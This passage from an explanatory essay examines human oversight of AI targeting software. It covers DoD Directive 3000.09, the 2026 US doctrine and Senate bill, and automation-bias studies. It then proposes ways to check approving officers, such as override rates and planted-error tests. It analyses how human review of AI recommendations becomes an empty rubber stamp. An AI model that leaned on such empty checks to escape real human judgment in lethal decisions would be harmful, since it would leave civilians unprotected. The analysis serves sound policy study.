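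The label fits less well for the officials who prepared the boarding. An approving officer who looks at Maven's screen knows that she is dealing with software, but these officials apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they could not have been deferring to it. They trusted a familiar kind of document, which normally meant that a trained person had weighed the evidence. It is still unclear what made them take a second look.

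## What the approving officer must do, and how to check it, 2012–2026

Most rules on automated force require a human somewhere in the decision, but few specify what that person has to do. An officer can usually satisfy such a rule by approving the use of force after eight seconds, without reading the intelligence, looking at a recent picture or considering other explanations.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

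In November 2012 Ash Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, according to Breaking Defense. The directive aimed to limit failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it the following week. Its best-known clause requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

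The Pentagon kept this clause when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. It also noticed that "shall" had become "will", a change an official attributed to the department's style guide. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn, worked at the Pentagon during the revision. He had told Breaking Defense that the directive's basic approach was sound.

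The vagueness has a practical justification. A Patriot crew under missile attack cannot deliberate for as long as a staff choosing target buildings ten days before a war, so any fixed standard would be wrong for one of them. But without a defined level, it is hard to show that an officer has fallen short.

Other parts of the directive are more definite. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment, and must teach them the system's limitations under realistic conditions. The display must distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against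 a sudden mass attack are exempt from this approval if they engage only equipment, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit that description, so the exemption probably covers the systems with the best-documented accidents.

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them and help rank them. The operator must still choose individual targets or a distinct group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than every tank of a certain model.

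This definition works well for officer A from the orchard example but badly for officer D. If D approves every target the weapon proposes out of habit, he has formally selected each one, but in practice the weapon has. Similarly, Hawley considered Patriot fully automatic in effect if nobody could notice its mistakes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

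### Rules for software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It therefore covers a ranking function inside a missile battery, but probably not a separate program that sends a target list to headquarters, even if both run the same calculation. The Pentagon's broader ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care with any AI they use.

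Even if the directive covered target lists, many of its safeguards would not have helped at Minab. They exist mainly to make a weapon do what its commander intends. The Tomahawks apparently hit the site the staff had chosen, but the staff was wrong about the site.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve these systems, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it includes no way to measure whether the training has worked.

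United Nations talks in Geneva have concentrated on weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025 the government experts at the talks worked on a draft that included automation bias among the problems for states to reduce in operators. They later agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open.

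The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 and gave the experts two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the treaty's members decide by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. Even a binding ban might not affect a system like Maven, because a commander approves each strike.

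### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in present systems, and it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Cummings's terms, this would be a move from management by consent towards management by exception, in which the attack goes ahead unless the officer stops it, so an inattentive officer permits the attack instead of delaying it.

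The same document warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to a passage quoted in Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, 2026). Commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or restricted human judgment. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon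 does not appear to have published it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define what the phrase requires. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main requirements: operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had passed neither by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

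| Text | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Only as part of a weapon | Appropriate judgment, with certified training |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Training that reduces automation bias |
| UN talks, to November 2026 | Probably not, if a person approves each attack | Not yet settled |
| US targeting doctrine, 2026 | Yes | Caution about relying on AI output |
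| Senate bill, 2026 | Probably, since it extends to military AI | Appropriate judgment, with the means to supervise and intervene |

None of these texts gives a way to tell whether an officer who approved a target had exercised judgment. The Senate's records would help, because they would show an investigator the basis for the software's choice, but an army would need separate evidence of the officer's reasons.

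Rules are also not always applied. In October 2026 the government auditors at GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey is better evidence that staffing is thin than that the weapons are dangerous.

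### Hunter and Bowen on the reasoning that command needs

These rules are based on the assumption that a human contributes something the machine cannot. In their 2023 article *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, the international relations scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that this is abduction, which command depends on. Abduction means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it. Machine learning instead uses induction, which extends patterns in past cases to new ones. Because they think one cannot replace the other, Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data or computing power will not make such systems fit to take command decisions.

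Petrov had no record of past nuclear attacks from which to estimate how often five reported launches meant war. He had to ask what would explain all his evidence, and a fault explained it better than an attack of five missiles did. A program trained on past alarms might also have judged this one false, but only because every past alarm had been false, and it would have judged a real attack the same way.

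The argument explains why an unusual case is dangerous for software that has done well on ordinary ones. It is less convincing as evidence of a permanent limit on what software can do. How a system learns does not determine what it can do afterwards, and language models that learned from patterns in text can now propose several explanations for a set of facts when asked. The chatbot that reported nuclear parts on the Chinese ship did something similar, but badly. Hunter and Bowen could reply that producing a plausible explanation is different from understanding a situation well enough to judge between explanations. That may be right, but the answer then depends partly on measuring how often the machine picks the true explanation, and whether it does worse than an officer in unfamiliar cases.

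Much of a headquarters' work also needs little abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Measuring 500 metres from a clinic or working out how many shells a battery has left is calculation, and doing it by hand adds only a risk of error. Hunter and Bowen's argument is therefore stronger against software used to infer what the enemy is doing than against software used for calculation. Target lists fall between the two, because a label such as "barracks" looks like a stored fact but records someone's earlier inference about what a building was for.

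People can be poor at abduction too. The Vincennes crew decided that they were facing an attacking F-14, then made the evidence of a climbing aircraft fit that explanation. So even if command needs this kind of reasoning, putting an officer in the chain does not guarantee it.

### When the human check is empty

If Hunter and Bowen are right that the software only matches patterns, and the approving officer presses the button by rote in response to the word "clear", nobody in the chain is asking what best explains the evidence. Requiring a human signature would then leave the decision with the software.

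A review that catches no errors can be worse than no review. Suppose an army will tolerate ten wrong approvals in 1,000. Without a human reviewer, it would have to wait for software that makes at most ten errors. If it believes a reviewer will catch 80 per cent of errors, it can accept software that makes 50, expecting her to stop 40. If she in fact catches none, all 50 get through, five times as many as the army meant to allow. The army would have been safer without her if it had kept the ten-error limit for the software.

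Having an approving officer also affects who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for an automated system they had little control over. Holding commanders personally accountable, as the June memorandum does, gives them a reason to care about the quality of the checks. But it does not give the lieutenant at the screen more time or better pictures, and she may be the one blamed for the result.

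### Deciding before the machine does

One remedy is to have the officer record her own judgment, with a reason, before the screen shows the machine's recommendation. She then has to form a view before she approves, and the army can compare her recorded judgment with the recommendation.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar devices in a 2021 study, *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to improve meals by replacing ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Together, these devices reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

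There is also evidence that requiring a provisional answer first has a drawback. In a 2022 study called *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with help from an AI. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have become attached to their first answers, which would replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. The finding is tentative because the study was so small, but an army that adopted the measure should count how often officers reject sound advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

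The measure also uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, because the officer does the whole task herself. An army could instead hide the machine's answer and require her to do the whole task in only one case out of ten, chosen at random. This would keep her in practice and show how often she and the machine disagree. It would not help much at a desk where the only evidence is a database entry, since she would just repeat the entry.

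### Showing the age of the data and other explanations

The label "Revolutionary Guard facility, last confirmed 2013" (the date is invented) gives a reviewer a reason to doubt that particular target, which "Revolutionary Guard facility" alone does not. The blanket reminder "Verify", which had not helped Skitka's students, gave them no reason to doubt one case in particular.

John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter found in 2006 that information about a particular case can help people who use an automated aid. Thirty flight instructors used one to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others also saw its confidence level, updated throughout the flight. Those who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse an action that was not working. An old date differs from a confidence level because it shows that the evidence may have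 expired, and no published experiment seems to have measured its effect on officers who approve targets. The date would also lose its value if nearly every fixed site had an old one, so staff would have to keep the data reasonably fresh for the exceptions to stand out.

Displays could also show other possible explanations for the evidence. Beside "barracks", the screen might list "barracks converted to civilian use" and the signs that would distinguish the two, such as a new wall or a separate gate. This is close to the reasoning that Hunter and Bowen say command requires. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that students judged evidence less one-sidedly when they had to consider the opposite result than when they were only told to be fair.

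A formal version, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", has done less well with professionals. Analysts list several explanations in a table and mark which pieces of evidence count against each. In a study reported in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. As with other procedures, people can fill in the table by rote.

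An army also has to decide where the rival explanations come from. If Maven's software generated them from the same outdated database entry, the officer might be choosing between a barracks and a depot. At Minab, the useful rival explanation was in a tool that was not connected to the database.

### Time and the power to refuse

A minimum review time would prevent the eight-second approval, but officer D could still wait for the button to become active without thinking about the case. Direct evidence on such limits is scarce, and in the pathology experiment time pressure made harmful changes larger but not more frequent. A minimum time would probably be most useful for protecting officer A, whose brigade could no longer order her to approve everything within ten seconds. Limiting the number of cases in a shift may help more because it would remove the reason to hurry.

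Time also helps only if the officer can refuse. She needs the authority to hold a target without proving that it is a school, and a superior who will not treat each query as a failure. The way an organisation distributes paperwork can affect whether she refuses. In a 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon told its offices to speed up approvals of defences against drones. Under the policy described in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, anyone who denies a request must document the reason and send it to a central task force. The release lists no such requirement for approvals. The memorandum deals with getting equipment into use and leaves the rules for operating it unchanged, and there are good reasons to want fast approval of a defensive system. But if a targeting desk worked the same way,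 refusing would take more work than approving, and a tired officer would have one more reason to accept the machine's recommendation.

Requiring a short reason for approvals too, such as "image from Tuesday shows launchers, no civilian entrance", would remove the imbalance. Officers could copy the same sentence from case to case, so a supervisor would have to check some of the reasons against the pictures. No experiment appears to have measured how much automation bias falls in a military staff when officers have the authority to refuse. The case for giving them that authority rests on incidents and on ordinary reasoning about incentives.

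Training on the machine's failures has better support from the early laboratory work, although the Patriot trials suggest that a short course will not be enough when events differ from those covered in training. The training also has to preserve the officer's skill at the task itself. Another section of the Senate's draft bill would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills.

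### What the delay costs

All these measures except better training slow the decision, and delay can also kill people. Suppose the mortar in the orchard fires one round a minute at a friendly platoon, and each round has a one in 200 chance of killing a soldier. A two-minute check then leads to an average of 0.01 deaths. Suppose also that, in every 500 requests, the check stops one bad request that would have killed ten people. It then saves an average of 0.02 lives per request, twice as many as the delay loses. A check longer than four minutes loses more lives than it saves, unless the extra time lets the officer catch more bad requests.

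These numbers are invented, and a real commander could not know them so precisely. He might also refuse to weigh his own soldiers against civilians one for one. The calculation still shows why a single review time for all targets makes little sense. If the target is a warehouse that threatens nobody tonight, an hour's delay does almost no harm, so the same chance of an error justifies a much longer check. If ballistic missiles are on their way to a city, even two minutes may be too long.

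Advocates of speed also argue that an army that decides faster may end a battle sooner, and the new targeting doctrine warns that opponents' advances in AI may force US forces to adopt fully autonomous systems. This is plausible for air defence but harder to apply to a list of fixed sites, which reviewers can check before the war begins. Deciding faster also helps only when the strike is useful. Time saved on a strike that hits a school has no military value, and the staff who must later investigate it may lose more hours than they gained.

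A sensible army would therefore require slow checks where delay matters little and the possible harm is great. It would have to choose these cases in advance, because a commander under pressure will tend to see the current case as urgent.

### What an override rate can show

Armies need a way to tell whether reviewing officers are checking the machine's advice, and the easiest number to collect is how often they reject it. A very low rejection rate could come from officers who approve advice without checking it, or equally from careful officers who use a good machine. The table shows four invented reviewers, each given 1,000 recommendations.

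| Reviewer | Machine's errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good machine | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Overrides at random, with a good machine | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Careful, with a poor machine | 100 | 85 | 80 | 20 |
| Inattentive, with a poor machine | 100 | 6 | 6 | 94 |

Three of the four reviewers override 0.6 per cent of the recommendations, yet the errors they let through range from one to 94. The reviewer with the highest override rate does good work but still lets through more errors than either reviewer with the good machine, so nobody could rank the four by override rate alone. If an army set a target rate of, say, 2 per cent, officers could meet it by rejecting 20 recommendations at random.

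The override rate becomes informative once the army knows how often the machine is wrong. Each override can catch at most one error, so if the machine makes 100 errors and the reviewer overrides it six times, at least 94 errors get through. An override rate below the error rate therefore proves that errors are getting through, whatever the reason. To measure the error rate, someone has to check a sample of recommendations against better evidence, but in war the correct answer may never be known. The error rate can also change when commanders lower a threshold or move the system to another country.

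### A planted-error test

A planted error avoids this difficulty because the trainers know the right answer. For example, an officer might pass a test by catching at least six of ten planted errors.

If p is the probability that she catches any one error, and catching one does not affect her chance of catching another, the probability that she catches exactly k of the ten is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of ten. For an officer who catches 80 per cent of errors, this gives 8.8 per cent for exactly six, 20.1 for seven, 30.2 for eight, 26.8 for nine and 10.7 for all ten, which add up to about a 97 per cent chance of passing.

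| Share of errors the officer usually catches | Chance of catching at least 6 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 97% |

The test separates good reviewers from very poor ones but is little help in judging those in between. An officer who misses half of all errors has a 38 per cent chance of passing, and a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A score of six is consistent with a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Trainers would need to plant more errors to certify individuals more accurately. They could also pool a whole unit's results, which would show the commander how reliable the unit's reviews are without labelling anyone.

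An officer who rejects every recommendation scores ten out of ten, so the test also needs sound recommendations and a limit on how many she may refuse. Suppose trainers add 90 sound recommendations and allow her to refuse up to nine of them. An officer who refuses 5 per cent of sound recommendations stays within the limit about 99 per cent of the time, while one who refuses 20 per cent stays within it less than 1 per cent of the time. An officer who catches 80 per cent of errors and refuses 5 per cent of sound recommendations passes both parts about 95 per cent of the time.

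The choice of errors can make these figures unreliable. If all ten errors are out-of-date lists, the result may depend only on whether the officer knows to check the date. For a poor reviewer who can spot only one kind of error in five, the chance of passing rises from 0.6 to 20 per cent if the trainers happen to use a single kind. Trainers should therefore mix different kinds of error, including some that no earlier test contained. Each error must also be detectable from evidence the officer could reach in the time allowed, because a test that depends on a database she cannot open measures the army's data system instead of her reviewing.

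Tests are usually easier than real work, and an officer will probably catch a larger share of errors in this one than on a normal night. The test has ten errors in a hundred cases, whereas a good system might make one error in a thousand, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, participants doing a task that resembled luggage screening missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30 per cent of those that appeared in 1 per cent.

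People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. An officer who has slept well and expects tricks will look at the date on every list. Airports deal with this by inserting images of guns and knives into X-rays of real bags during ordinary work, then telling screeners straight afterwards that the threat was artificial. A targeting staff could plant false targets in the same way while it reviews fixed sites before a campaign. It would need a technical block to keep a planted target from reaching a weapon, and someone outside the review team to remove the false entries. Even then, officers might start to treat a real anomaly as another test and report it with less urgency.

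Comparing results from both versions would help the army tell whether officers are unable to catch errors or are able to but don't. If officers catch 80 per cent of the errors in an announced test but only 30 per cent of similar errors planted in their daily work, they have the skill and the evidence but are not using them, and the commander should look at their workload, orders and habits. If they catch 30 per cent in both, more time and sterner reminders will probably achieve little until they learn the task or get better pictures.
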